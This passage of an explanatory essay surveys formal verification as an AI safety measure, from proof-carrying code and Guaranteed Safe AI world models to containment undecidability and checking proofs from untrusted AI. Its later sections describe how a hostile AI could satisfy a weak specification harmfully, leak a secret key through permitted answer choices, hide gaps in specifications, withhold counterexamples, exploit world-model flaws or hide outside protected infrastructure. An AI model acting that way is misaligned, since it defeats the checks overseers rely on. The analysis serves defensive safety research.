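Suppose the program reads `A[i]` only after testing that 0 ≤ i and i < n, so the proof is trivial. If an attacker deletes the test i < n before the program arrives, the computer generates a condition that is not valid, so the proof fails. If the attacker finds a change that leaves the proof valid, the changed program still obeys the policy.

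Linux checks eBPF programs for a similar purpose, but its kernel has to determine that each program is safe without a supplied proof. With proof-carrying code, the author finds the proof, so the computer can accept programs whose safety is hard to prove.

### Machines that demand proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending formal verification to all powerful computers and many other machines. AI would discover useful knowledge and algorithms, turn them into programs, and prove that the programs meet their specifications. Secure hardware would run only programs with such proofs.

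One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make its DNA, and spreads it with drones. Under their plan, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would all require proofs of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage. Nuclear weapons and biological laboratories would get this protection first, followed by AI chips and the factories that make them.

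Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the deployed programs will not be neural networks, because they consider the inner workings of networks too messy to verify. Networks are very good at learning, but they think an ordinary program can then carry out what a network has learned. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI.

They also argue that this is probably the only approach that can work. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find. This is right in principle, because checking every state amounts to a proof. But a computer with one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. A system can be safe even if every proof of its safety is too long to write down, so a failed search for a proof does not show that an attack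 exists.

### World models

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches that includes Tegmark and Omohundro's. Each approach has three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings, which predicts what each of its outputs would lead to.
- **Safety specification:** a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable.
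- **Verifier:** a method that proves that the AI system meets the specification within the world model, or that puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model has the same role as the formal model of a processor in the xv6 proof, but it may have to describe traffic or a patient's body. The AI system can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can check what it does.

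Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from a simulator learned by a network to a description proved to follow from the laws of physics. The most ambitious safety specification would capture everything people want in every situation, though a narrower one is enough for many uses.

For a self-driving car, they suggest a specification that ranks traffic and safety rules by priority. The world model would cover the road, the weather, other vehicles and people. While the car drives, monitors would check whether the world model's assumptions still held. If they didn't, a backup system would take over that has fewer rules to obey and assumes less about its surroundings.

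The British research agency ARIA has tried to put these ideas into practice through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which began under David Dalrymple and aimed at quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. One part would build a shared platform for world models, specifications and proofs. Another would develop the machine learning needed to use that platform, with a budget of £18 million according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

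ARIA stopped the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. The programme's director explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier AI to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and the programme has shifted toward applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. These targets are much easier to specify than an AI system's effects on the world.

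### Code, networks and consequences

A machine that makes DNA to order could use AI to screen the orders. Someone might then want to prove any of three claims:

- The screening program never accepts a sequence on a given list of pathogens.
- The neural network that examines unfamiliar sequences recognizes every dangerous one.
- Nothing the machine makes will ever harm anyone.

The first claim is about code, and proving it looks well within reach after the 2026 proofs about libraries, Signal and xv6. The claim doesn't cover dangerous sequences that are missing from the list.

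The second claim is about what a trained network computes. The mathematics of a network is simple, because it consists of additions, multiplications and a few other fixed operations. Here is a tiny network with one input, x, between −1 and 1:

```
u := max(0, x);  v := max(0, −x)
y := u + v
```

To prove that y ≤ 1.5, we could use a fast method that tracks the range of each variable separately. Since u and v both lie between 0 and 1, this method only shows that y lies between 0 and 2. It doesn't account for the fact that u and v can't both be positive. We can use this fact by splitting the proof into two cases. If x ≥ 0, then v = 0, and if x ≤ 0, then u = 0, so y is at most 1 in both cases. But a network with n units like u and v may need up to 2ⁿ cases.

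Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that such problems are NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always works. They still proved useful facts about networks of 300 units that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, such as that a network never classifies the way as clear when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned overview, puts the limit on network size at about a million neurons for some specialized cases. A typical property proved at that scale is that small changes to one particular photograph don't change the network's label for it. This doesn't show that the label is right, or that the network handles other photographs well.

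Better methods would probably raise the limit, but the networks that worry people most also lack a specification. Nobody has a formula that identifies dangerous DNA sequences, for example. If somebody did, a program could apply it directly, and the network would be useful only if it was faster.

Where a formula does exist, a proven program can sometimes replace the network. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted its algorithm as a Python program, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the training data. The speaker called this a toy example. The proof covers only the extracted program, so a user who wants the guarantee has to run that program instead of the network.

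Other proofs cover the machinery that runs a network. According to Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, the company SF-Tensor is formalizing the language of Nvidia's chips in Lean to prove that the low-level programs running on them are correct. Such a proof can show that a chip multiplies a network's numbers correctly, but the network can still approve a dangerous sequence even when all its arithmetic is right.

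The third claim, that nothing the machine makes will harm anyone, is about the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) found no proof of such a claim for any engineered system. Proving one would require a world model that somebody has good reason to trust, and none exists for DNA.

### The argument from undecidability

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no algorithm can keep a superintelligent AI fully under control. Such an algorithm would have to decide whether a program R, given an input D, will harm people. To show that this is impossible, they take any program T with an input I and build a new program:

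```
run T on I
harm people
```

The new program harms people exactly when T stops on I, so, as in the proof of Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always recognize harmful programs.

Under their definition, a machine is containable if a control strategy can block it whenever it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. A gatekeeper that runs only systems with a proof of safety drops the second requirement, since it may refuse a safe system. In return, it never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. It only has to check the supplied proof, which always takes a finite time.

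Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, called the containment algorithm "unusable" in Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. That is true of an algorithm that must decide every case correctly, but a gatekeeper that is allowed to refuse is usable. Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that any practical method will have a positive error rate. The gatekeeper's errors are all refusals of safe systems, provided the policy and the checker are correct.

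*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers choose which programs to build. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program, so proving it safe would mean proving every program safe. CSER replies that designers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs.

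Even that restriction may be unnecessary. The impossibility proof assumes that running T is harmless, because T has no connection to the outside world. Only the second line of the new program does harm. Designers could therefore let an AI system run any program in isolation and require a proof before each action that affects the outside world. The halting problem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that such a system never acts on the outside world without an accepted proof.

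Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard prediction is with about 40 five-state Turing machines that nobody had proved to run forever. Researchers have since determined whether each one halts.

### What refusal costs

So using a gatekeeper overcomes the objection as a matter of logic, but it means refusing some safe systems. Refusing some of them loses nothing of value. One example is a program that runs the 215-state machine from the termination section and harms people if the machine stops. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops and the program is harmless, but a gatekeeper that accepts only proofs in ZF will always refuse it.

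It matters more when a gatekeeper refuses a useful system because nobody can write a specification for it or find a proof. A gatekeeper that required proof that a chatbot's advice never harms anyone would refuse every current chatbot. The gatekeeper's owner would have to give up chatbots or accept a narrower guarantee, such as that the chatbot cannot open a network connection.

Refusing to start a system is usually safe, but blocking an action while the system is running may not be. If an AI system controls a patient's breathing machine, doing nothing can kill the patient. The self-driving car's backup system addresses this problem by switching to a simpler controller with its own proof. But designers need a safe alternative for every situation where the gatekeeper might refuse an action.

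The cost also gives developers a reason to weaken the specification. If a profitable system fails the check, adding a precondition or dropping a requirement may be much cheaper than redesigning the system, and the gatekeeper will accept a proof of the weaker specification. Whoever controls the specification therefore needs to be independent of the people who lose money when a system is refused.

A gatekeeper also protects only the machines it is installed on. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global industry standard, enforced by the makers of powerful hardware. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* would make it illegal to deploy artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits, as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. In a discussion of Dickson's article, Omohundro agreed that an AI system hiding outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem. He said his long-term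 designs require all AI systems to run on one proven infrastructure, and that the period before then carries the highest risk. A better prover can't solve this, because the hidden system never submits anything for checking.

### Systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building only AI systems that are certain to stop. They assume that a judge already exists, meaning a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. The judge is a specification that a computer can run.

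If an AI system always stops, a filter can pass each of its outputs to the judge, release the ones the judge approves, and replace the rest with a default output. Every released output then satisfies the judge, whatever the AI system computes. This is a runtime check, like testing the result of a division routine before returning it. The filter needs a judge that always stops and, for every input, a default that the judge accepts. The breathing machine might not have an acceptable default for every input.

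Melo and colleagues also point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed size, so one could in principle check every input. But there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, or about 10²³⁶, which is far too many to check in practice.

The guarantee of stopping may not hold when a program calls the network repeatedly, as AI agents do, because each call stops but the agent may go on forever. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, much like fuel. They also suggest subtracting from the agent's reward a penalty that grows with running time, so that continuing eventually becomes worse than stopping.

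The counter works whatever the agent is trying to do, while the cost works only if the agent pursues the goal its designers gave it. The paper sets out to determine whether a trained system does so. A designer who needs a guarantee should therefore use the counter.

Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too. The earlier program that runs M for n steps is a counterexample if inputs can be of any size. If both input size and running time are limited, these properties can be decided by checking every input, but that may still be impractical. The paper suggests 2⁸⁰ as a tractable size, but at a billion checks per second, that many checks would take one computer about 38 million years, or a million computers 38 years.

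Halting also doesn't prevent harm. In Alfonseca and colleagues' construction, the harmful program halts. An agent that sends one dangerous order to a laboratory and then stops has met the time limit, but the consequences continue. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't provide it, and they leave the hardest part, writing the judge, to others.

### Harm and the physical world

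Dickson's objections would remain even if an algorithm could answer every question about programs. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can describe the relevant parts of the world in symbols accurately enough.

Dickson's example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to rule out failures caused by software flaws, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

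The DNA machine is harder, because a new virus acts on a whole body over months or years. In 2022, researchers simulated a minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

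Harm can be as hard to define as to predict. A genuine photograph with a misleading caption may spread a false belief. Dickson asks whether this counts as misinformation, and points out that a chatbot's developers can't know where people will post its answers.

A commenter on Dickson's article objects that you can prove something useful about a DNA machine without simulating a body. Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which requires only a check against known sequences. But Dickson notes that they also propose proving that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit for any given sequence. The commenter's point doesn't answer Dickson's objection to that broader claim.

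Omohundro answers that physicists already know the laws governing everything in ordinary life. Other commenters argued about whether this helps, using the freezing of water as an example. One was confident that an unlimited computer could calculate the freezing point from those laws alone. Another replied that in practice scientists use experiments on real water to choose their approximations. The second point matters more for a proof, because every approximation needs a proved limit on its error. Those limits are missing, which is a more immediate problem than the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a future revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant.

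A world model doesn't have to predict everything, however. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting the people in it behave in many ways and proving safety for every one of those behaviours. For example, a car's world model might assume only that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. If the car can always stop in time under that assumption, nobody has to predict where the pedestrian will go.

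This works much less well for conversation. If we assume a listener may react to a sentence in any way, every sentence might lead to harm, and the AI system must stay silent. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence from January 2025, says that the approach covers AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A critic replied by asking how anyone would describe human psychology in a way that includes every real reaction. The description would also have to exclude enough imaginary reactions to leave the AI system something to say, and it is hard to see how to do both.

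Defenders also point out that a guarantee can be a probability. Martinez Suñe objects to Dickson's claim that the approach promises a failure rate of zero, since Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper limit on the risk. If a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system should meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, that lower bound is only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

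The formula is correct, but someone has to estimate ε from experience because no proof supplies it. An AI system can make past experience misleading by choosing actions that nobody has tried before. If the system is optimizing for a particular result, it may even favour actions for which the world model is wrong, because those are the ones whose harm the verifier fails to detect.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. According to sources they cite, about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. An imperfect world model can clearly be very valuable. But a hostile AI system might seek out the model's weak points, which wind and traffic don't do to a bridge.

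Monitoring a system while it runs is useful even with a proof, because the monitor checks the assumptions on which the proof depends. The proof establishes that the car is safe if pedestrians stay below 3 metres per second, and the monitor checks whether they do. One critic of the January 2025 defence overlooked this in arguing that monitoring "would be entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring helps only if it detects a broken assumption early enough for the backup system to act.

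### What the 2026 code proofs change

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI could not yet prove programs correct at the scale they needed, but might soon. For ordinary software, they have turned out largely right. Anthropic presents its proofs about 123 libraries as evidence that verification no longer takes years of expert effort.

| Objection | Effect of the 2026 code proofs |
|---|---|
| Proofs take too much expert labour | Much weaker for software |
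| No algorithm recognizes every safe program | None, though it never ruled out proofs about particular programs |
| Large networks have no usable specification | None |
| Harm is hard to define | None, except where a narrow substitute such as "no crash" is enough |
| The world model may be wrong | Little, because these proofs describe processors and operating systems, not people or weather |
| Competitors will skip the proofs | Somewhat weaker, because proofs cost less |

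Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs about DNA machines and drones would be so valuable that we should already have examples if they were practical. The same argument would have counted against proving ordinary libraries safe, which Claude had done two years later. But the main obstacle for libraries was the labour of writing proofs, which AI could take over, while the main obstacle for DNA machines is that nobody knows enough biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. That figure is a guess, and AI may speed up biology too, but the progress would have to come from experiments as well as proofs.

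The code proofs also suggest a better way to handle one of the hardest specifications to write. A commenter on Dickson's article asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Each message might look harmless, and the specification would have to describe every system on the internet that the program could reach.

It is much easier to prove that the database server handles every possible message safely. Its developers need a specification only for their own program, and the proof covers messages from attackers, careless programmers and AI systems. Omohundro said in the same discussion that he aims to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, a more modest goal than proving that an AI system never does harm. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Verified software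 can stop an AI system from breaking into a server, but the system could still persuade an employee to hand over the password.

### Accepting work from an untrusted AI

Omohundro wants trusted machines to use the work of untrusted AI systems by checking the proofs those systems supply. Such a system might deliver a program, a proof and a specification together.

A learned model can safely supply the proof because the checker rejects bad proofs, apart from the rare checker faults described earlier. The model can also supply the program, but the proof protects us only from what the specification forbids. A careless model will probably write an ordinary program that meets the specification, while a hostile one can look for the most harmful program that still meets it.

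A specification that is good enough for a trusted programmer may be too weak for an untrusted AI. For example, suppose a program searches the array [3, 2, 1, 3] for the value 3, and the specification allows it to return either position 0 or position 3. A hostile program that knows a secret key could return position 0 when the next bit of the key is 0 and position 3 when it is 1. Every answer would be correct and the proof would be valid, but anyone who saw the answers could read the key. Requiring the first position would prevent this, although the program might still signal through the time it takes to answer.

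The AI system can't safely supply the specification, because it could leave out a requirement, add a precondition that no input meets, or hide either change in a definition that few people will read. Human readers missed some accidental gaps even in short specifications, and they would probably miss more if the gaps were hidden deliberately. The AI system can't safely supply the world model either. If the world model contains no people, a proof that a drone never hits anyone doesn't show that the drone is safe around people.

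An untrusted AI can still help people write a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems criticize proposed specifications and find cases where two candidates give different results. A person can judge such a case without trusting the system that found it. But a hostile system can withhold the most important case, so its failure to report a problem is only weak evidence that the specification is correct. Other AI systems and people need to check the specification too.

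Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. This restriction now looks stricter than necessary. An untrusted AI could supply a checker and a proof about it, as Claude did with con-leche, as long as people write the statement of what the checker guarantees and an older checker confirms the proof.
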